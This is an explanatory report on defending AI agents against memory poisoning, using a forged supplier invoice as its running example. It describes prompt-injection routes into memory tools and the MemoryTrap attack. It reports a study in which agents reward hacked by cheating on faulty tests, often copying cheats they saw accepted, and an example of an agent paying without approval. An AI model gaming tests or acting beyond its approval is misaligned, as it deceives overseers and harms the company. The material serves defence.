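| What checks them before a payment? | The application has to | The application has to | The application has to |
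| Date checked | December 2026 | December 2026 | Version 0.1.2, July 2026 |

The same questions apply to other frameworks, such as LangGraph and Letta, and the most important is what checks the labels before an agent acts. Zep's access policies, for example, control who can read or change memory but don't authorise actions in other systems.

A label can block something only if code reads it. In Velida, *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, a developer describes his own health assistant, which records who sent each message, when, and which tools the agent used. When a user reopens an old conversation, the program loads its messages and treats them all as equally trustworthy. An investigator could use the records, but they don't affect what the agent does.

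Even a framework with good controls may not support all of them in its default functions. Zep's default function for fetching a user's context applies access policies but doesn't accept metadata filters. A team that labels every episode correctly but calls this function without a policy could still give the model approved and unapproved material together.

Zep applies its filters during the search, so it can return approved entries even when an attacker's entries match the query better. Suppose a search returns 15 entries and an attacker has planted 15 that match best. An application that filters the results afterwards would remove all 15 and have nothing left.

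Coding agents such as Claude Code keep memory in ordinary files. Labels that the runtime adds when the model saves a note therefore can't cover changes made by other programs, as in the MemoryTrap attack. According to OWASP, that attack also reached the configuration for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically during a session. Anthropic's fix gave planted notes less authority but didn't record where a note came from.

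### General and narrow write tools

The simplest way to give a model memory is a tool that stores any text. Glama's *add_memory* documents one for Mem0. The tool requires a plain sentence and also accepts any metadata and a user ID that overrides the default. If the model fills in these arguments and the server doesn't check them, an attacker could use prompt injection to control the content, its source label and which user's memory it is stored in.

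Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* contrasts a general tool, remember(text), with a narrow one:

record_user_preference(subject, field, value, source_event)

The narrow tool limits what one input can change only if code restricts its arguments. If "field" and "value" accept any string, the assistant can store a preference with the field "invoice approval" and the value "not needed". The model also shouldn't choose the source event, because it could name the clerk's request instead of the invoice.

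For the accounts assistant, the runtime could handle these points as follows:

```text
# General tool: the model controls the whole entry.
remember(text):
    memory.save(text)

# Narrow tool: the model supplies three values.
propose_supplier_detail(supplier_id, field, value):
    require supplier_id is in supplier_register
    require field is "bank_account" or "currency"
    require value has the correct format for field

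    memory.save_candidate(
        supplier_id, field, value,
        source_event = runtime.current_event(),
        lineage = runtime.sources_in_prompt(),
        review_state = "unreviewed")

# Payment tool: the model cannot supply an account number.
pay(supplier_id, amount):
    account = supplier_register.approved_account(supplier_id)
    require manager_approved(supplier_id, account, amount)
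    bank.transfer(account, amount)
```

Each entry is validated before it is saved, and the runtime adds the labels itself. The schema keeps out the remark about approval, but the tool saves the false account number as an unreviewed candidate that still needs promotion.

As Zep advises, the payment tool looks up sensitive values in the company's own records instead of copying them from memory. The false number in memory then doesn't change where the money goes, unless someone copies it into the supplier register.

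### Finding and removing what came from a bad source

Stored provenance is useful after an attack even if no code checked it beforehand. If the company learns that the invoice was forged but has no record of lineage, someone has to search memory for the account number, which could miss summaries that expressed it differently. Otherwise, they have to clear the whole memory and lose everything useful in it.

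With Zep, an investigator could work through these steps:

1. Find the invoice's episode and list every fact and entity linked to it.
2. Change the episode's review state so that searches for approved material no longer accept the invoice as a source.
3. Delete the episode. Zep then removes derived facts that no other episode supports.
4. Restore the supplier's real account number. Zep marked it as invalid when the invoice contradicted it, and deleting the invoice doesn't reverse this.
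5. Check the supplier's summary, because Zep doesn't rewrite the summary of an entity that other episodes also mention.

The rule in step 3 protects facts that have another honest source, but it can also preserve false facts. If the attacker sent three invoices with the same account number, deleting one invoice leaves the number in memory. The number could also remain if the assistant saved its weekly summary as a new episode. An investigator might miss that summary unless the application recorded that it came from the invoice.

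Zep stores four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, and when Zep recorded each of those changes. The time a fact became true comes from the content, so an attacker can backdate a change of bank in an invoice. The application or the service sets the recording time, so an investigator can still list everything Zep recorded on the day the invoice arrived, regardless of the date on the invoice. This fails if the model can write to Zep directly and set the recording time.

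A program could also detect the attack before any money is paid by checking these records every hour for reviewed facts that unreviewed episodes have displaced. A clerk would have time to call the supplier in the three weeks before the payment.

A lineage link is enough for cleanup if it shows that a source may have influenced an entry. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support because a false entry can cause an action without justifying it. They also found few reports of tamper-protected records among the systems they reviewed, so an attacker who can edit the store might also remove the evidence.

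### OWASP's recommendations

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts. ASI06, the entry on memory and context poisoning, has nine guidelines, which Velida quotes. The table summarises them and applies each to the false account number.

| Guideline | What it recommends | Likely effect in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
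| Data protection | Encrypt data and give each component only the access it needs | None, because the assistant is allowed to save the note |
| Content validation | Scan memory writes and model outputs before saving them | Little, because the number looks normal |
| Segmentation | Separate users, sessions and subject areas | Separate memories for each clerk would block the note, but also useful supplier notes |
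| Access and retention | Accept only authenticated, curated sources and limit how long data stays | Blocks the number if invoices don't count as curated |
| Provenance and anomalies | Record sources and look for suspicious updates | Could flag the change of account |
| Self-reinforcement | Keep the agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory | Stops the weekly summary from making the number look trusted |
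| Resilience | Test attacks, keep snapshots and require human review of high-risk actions | A manager could stop the payment |
| Expiry | Remove unverified entries after a time | Works only if the note expires within three weeks |
| Weighted retrieval | Require two factors, such as a provenance score and a human check, for high-impact entries | Keeps the number out of the prompt until someone confirms it |

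None of the nine guidelines calls for typed fields, so a developer could follow all of them and still store free text. The last guideline is stricter than the trust bonus in the Aegis tests because it sets a condition that high similarity can't override.

The details of an implementation can undo much of this protection. Velida sketches trust scores for his assistant that start at 1, meaning full trust, unless the application sets a lower value. The score then falls with age:

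trust after d days = initial trust × e^(−0.01d)

The agent keeps messages that score at least 0.5. An unlabelled forged invoice would still score 0.81 after three weeks and stay above the threshold for 69 days. Another function in the sketch accepts a high-scoring message without human verification if it is less than 24 hours old, so a new forgery would pass that check too. A starting score of 0 would be safer, with higher scores only for channels the runtime has authenticated.

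OWASP also offers a free tool, Agent Memory Guard, which classifies memory entries by source and can restore earlier snapshots of memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool's benchmark has 40 hand-picked attack payloads, which is too few to estimate how often the tool would miss a new attack.

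## What stays exposed when the model's output is trusted

The runtime must use the model's output, so the protection from typed fields depends on which values each field still allows.

### The worst-value rule

Let V be the set of values a field allows, and let M(x) be the value the model returns after reading input x. If the runtime enforces the type, then

M(x) ∈ V for every input x

This guarantee does not determine which member of V the model returns. An attacker who controls x may be able to choose, and a developer should assume that they can choose any member. The field is then safe to act on only if

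max over v in V of loss(v) ≤ the loss the developer accepts

where loss(v) is the harm from acting on v when v is wrong. The model's accuracy does not appear in this rule. A model that reads 99.9 percent of ordinary invoices correctly may still return the attacker's value every time it reads an invoice forged for that purpose.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get their quarantined agent to return misleading values, but they treat this as a separate problem from prompt injection. The zero attack success rates in their experiments therefore don't cover it.

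Suppose a shop's agent reads complaints and fills in one yes-or-no field, where "yes" pays a refund of at most $20. If the shop gets 1,000 complaints a month, an attacker who could turn every answer into "yes" would cost it up to $20,000. Having an employee check every complaint by hand would cost $5,000, at ten minutes each and $30 an hour. The shop should therefore cap the monthly total as well as each refund, for example at $2,000, so that even the worst month costs less than checking by hand.

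An agent that makes payments needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. In simulated tests, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that splitting a payment into small pieces always got past a limit on single payments, but never did once the system also limited the total.

Suppose the model supplies a 14-digit account number for an $8,000 payment. Most of the 10^14 possible values are harmless, because no such account exists and the bank would reject the payment. But if the model supplies the number of the attacker's account, the company loses $8,000. Check digits don't prevent this, because the attacker's account is real and its number passes the check.

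A better restriction is to let the model choose only among the accounts of, say, 40 registered suppliers. Unless the attacker is one of them, the worst outcome is a payment to the wrong supplier, a known company that can return the money.

A developer also has to apply the rule to combinations of fields. A list of 40 suppliers and a $10,000 limit may each look reasonable, but together they allow a $10,000 payment to a firm that usually sells the company $50 of stationery. The runtime could prevent this by comparing the amount with an open purchase order.

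### Valid values that are wrong

Models often fill in fields wrongly even when nobody is attacking. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema, then comparing each value with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were right, and it got every field right in 48.6 percent of records. The best model scored 83.0 percent on individual values, and no model scored above 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts.

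These figures probably overstate the problem. The scoring required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American". With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7 percent. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The researchers work for a vendor whose model was among the 21 tested.

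Enforcing the schema more strictly does little to improve accuracy. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema for three models, accuracy on the meeting transcripts changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no gain in correct tool calls for models that already produced the right format.

Small models benefit more from schema enforcement. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Enforcement made every output fit its schema and corrected some values, such as prices written as text. But it could not make a model add a second tool call that the task needed and the schema did not require. In one case, a model produced an email that fit the schema but whose body was just a row of list numbers.

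A schema can cause errors. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that when a receipt showed no invoice number, Gemini often invented a plausible one to fill the field. A developer can reduce this by allowing "not found" as a value.

Even small errors can be expensive. In an example from *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a model misread $29,314 as $29,114, and this $200 error put the final tax decision off by $1,956.

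Ordinary code can catch many of these mistakes. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that looks for each value in the original document, near a label such as "Amount Due", and then checks that the line items add up. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) gives some evidence that matching works. On a difficult dataset, Claude Sonnet 5 got 49.0 percent of the fields right, but values that matched the source text were right 35 percentage points more often than values that did not.

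These checks don't stop the invoice attack, because the false account number is on the invoice, next to the right label. A better model doesn't help much either if its input is false. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested models on office documents whose extracted text differs from what a person sees. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave the attacker's version in all ten trials of every scenario. Claude checked an inflated invoice total against the line items, but the attacker had inflated those in the extracted text too, so Claude concluded that the total was right.

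The best defence is to re-read the value from the system of record, the database the company treats as authoritative. A payment tool that looks up account numbers in the supplier register already does this, and it could also take the amount from the purchase order. The worst-value rule still applies to the choice of record, and the company has to update those records without relying on the assistant's notes.

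### Errors that enter memory without an attacker

Suppose the supplier really changes banks. A clerk confirms the new account by telephone and types it into the chat, but the assistant saves the number with one wrong digit. The entry's author is the agent, its lineage leads to a trusted user, and its signature is valid. TMA-NM's action gate checks whether a value derives from external entries, and this one does not. Check digits in the account number would probably expose the error, but amounts and dates don't have check digits.

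Once an error is in memory, it tends to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately distorted values in an agent's memory. The failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 80 percent of the distorted values were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The agent cited the distorted record in 97 percent of its wrong answers, so those answers appeared well supported.

An agent is also less likely to notice an error after it has discarded the original conversation. In a small manual test, *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) found that an agent never recovered from an altered fact once it had cleared its history, because it had nothing left to compare the fact with.

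Deleting a wrong entry only partly fixes the problem. In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) found that agents reached the correct outcome 80.7 percent of the time with the right record and 45.3 percent with the record removed, only modestly better than with the wrong record. The agent needed the information, so someone had to replace the entry with a verified one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that a wrong note can influence the agent's later work, and the agent may write new notes based on that work. Deleting the first note does not remove the later ones.

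Repeated rewriting makes this worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that small errors accumulated as a model revised its own notes, and in the clearest case an agent got worse at the problems its notes came from. Preventing the model from rewriting old notes improved the score by 6.8 points, and also hiding those notes while it wrote new ones improved it by 26.8 points.

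The best defence for exact values is to have the runtime copy them instead of the model. The model can mark where the account number appears in the clerk's message, and the runtime can copy the digits from there. This prevents typing errors, but the model may still mark the wrong number.

Lineage links help with lessons and summaries if the runtime also keeps the original material. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) points out that these links let an agent check a note but don't themselves verify it. Developers can also use the *HaluMem* (2025) benchmark to measure where errors arise, because it scores extraction, updating and answering separately. *HaluMem* reports that errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

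### Answers that no gate checks

A clerk may ask the assistant for a supplier's account number and type the answer into the bank's website. If the number is the attacker's, the money goes to the attacker without any gate running, because the agent itself has taken no consequential action. Louck says that TMA-NM's guarantee does not cover such answers and that the risk is mitigated, not eliminated. The risk is considerable, given how far accuracy fell in the Aegis tests after an attacker added three false entries per question.

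The worst-value rule is little help here, because an answer can contain any text and the harm depends on what the reader does with it. The best defence is to handle questions about sensitive values separately. The runtime can answer them directly from the supplier register, and the company can require clerks to make payments through the gated tool. For other questions, the runtime can show each value's origin beside it, such as "from an unconfirmed invoice". Ordinary code should write that label, because a model might leave it out.

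### Output that another program runs as code

The same string can be harmless text in one program and a command in another. If the assistant copies a supplier's name from an invoice and the runtime pastes it into a database query, certain punctuation in the name can make the database treat the rest of the name as part of the command. A web browser may run code hidden in a name, and a spreadsheet may treat the name as a formula.

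Numbers and choices from a fixed list are rarely dangerous in this way, but opaque variables can be, because the runtime inserts their text into a form or query without anyone reading it.

The runtime therefore has to validate or encode each value for its destination:

- For a database, it should send the query and the values separately, as parameters.
- For a web page, it should encode special characters so that the browser displays them as text.
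- For a shell, the program that runs typed commands, it should avoid building a command from text. It can start a fixed program and pass the value as a single argument.

This largely solves the problem for ordinary values, because databases and browsers can keep data separate from code in a way that language models can't.

Typed memory and provenance tracking don't help when the model's job is to write the command, as with a coding agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine command that runs a setup script. Anyone who approves the command also approves whatever code the script contains. The developer can instead offer the agent a few fixed operations, or run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do.

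### Approval that the model reports

The model may read in an invoice that the manager has approved a payment and repeat it, or it may confuse two payments and report the wrong one as approved. If the runtime accepts the model's statement as approval, it has created a yes-or-no field in which a wrong "yes" can let an unapproved payment through.

Kodathala and colleagues propose two conditions for an approval to count. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action the runtime then carries out. Like TMA-NM, European payment rules already tie an approval to the exact amount and payee, and they also require the payer to see both. A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition if the agent, or anyone else who can write in that chat, could have supplied it.

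The best defence is therefore to ask for approval through a separate channel that the agent can't write to, such as a confirmation screen that ordinary code controls. That code should build the description from the actual payment request. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30 percent of harmful requests when they read the agent's description, and 98 percent when trusted code displayed the request. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study had no human participants.

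### Approving without checking

People are often poor at this kind of review. They can get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

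Anthropic published these figures to support a product change, and the testers weren't protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual. But surveys also suggest that people often approve actions without checking them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 percent. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others), perhaps because the two groups differed in other ways. The sample was not representative, and the answers rely on memory.

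A long run of approvals is a bad reason for a runtime to stop asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

The best solution is to ask for approval less often and show more information each time. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. The accounts assistant could list the day's routine payments together for the manager to approve. It would send a separate request for any payment to a changed account, showing the old and new account numbers side by side.

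A company can also have a model review the requests. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But the verdict is again a model's output with two possible values, and a wrong "allow" lets a dangerous command through. After Anthropic improved the check, it still missed 7 percent of attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to get past it. For payments, the check should supplement fixed rules rather than replace them.

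### Accurate records of bad conduct

Suppose an agent once paid a supplier without the manager's approval, and the payment log correctly lists the payment as completed. A second agent reads the log and concludes that this supplier's payments don't need approval. The entry is true and its provenance is correct, so neither typed memory nor provenance tracking would reject it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy bad conduct from a shared record. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also read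 their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated too. One explanation for the copying is that agents treat acceptance as permission. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The record also shows agents a method that works, which may explain why many copied rejected cheats. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent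 of the others.

The evidence is weaker for memory that lasts between sessions. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid considers it an open question whether a cheat in shared memory has lasting effects. All the tasks were programming problems, so the results may not carry over to payments.

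Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach other agents before the label is applied. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent still copied one labelled as accepted. A company could also move records of bad conduct to a log that only auditors read, although Vaid did not test whether this helps. For the accounts assistant, a fixed approval rule in the runtime is again the best defence.

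### What better models could change

| Failure | Could a better model reduce it? | What follows from the design |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker chooses a harmful valid value | Sometimes, if the document has signs of fraud | The field still allows the value, and a good forgery has no such signs |
| The model saves its own error | Yes | A rare error still persists until someone corrects it |
| A false entry produces a misleading answer | Sometimes, if other evidence contradicts the entry | No gate checks the answer |
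| Another program runs the output as code | Only slightly | The receiving program determines what counts as code |
| The model wrongly reports approval | Yes | The runtime still accepts the model's word |
| People approve without checking | Indirectly, if the agent needs to ask less often | The decision still depends on a person's attention |
| Agents imitate bad conduct | Yes, judging by differences between models | The record still shows that the conduct worked |

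Progress on unprompted errors may be uneven. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the share of values GPT-5.4 got right on text was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the older GPT-4.1's, despite much larger gains on reasoning tests. Chavan found clearer improvements with size among very small models.

Models differ most in how readily they imitate cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result for one model in one setting doesn't guarantee good results for other models or settings.

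Better models could also make human review less reliable. If the assistant prepares thousands of correct payments for each bad one, the manager has even less reason to look closely at the next request.
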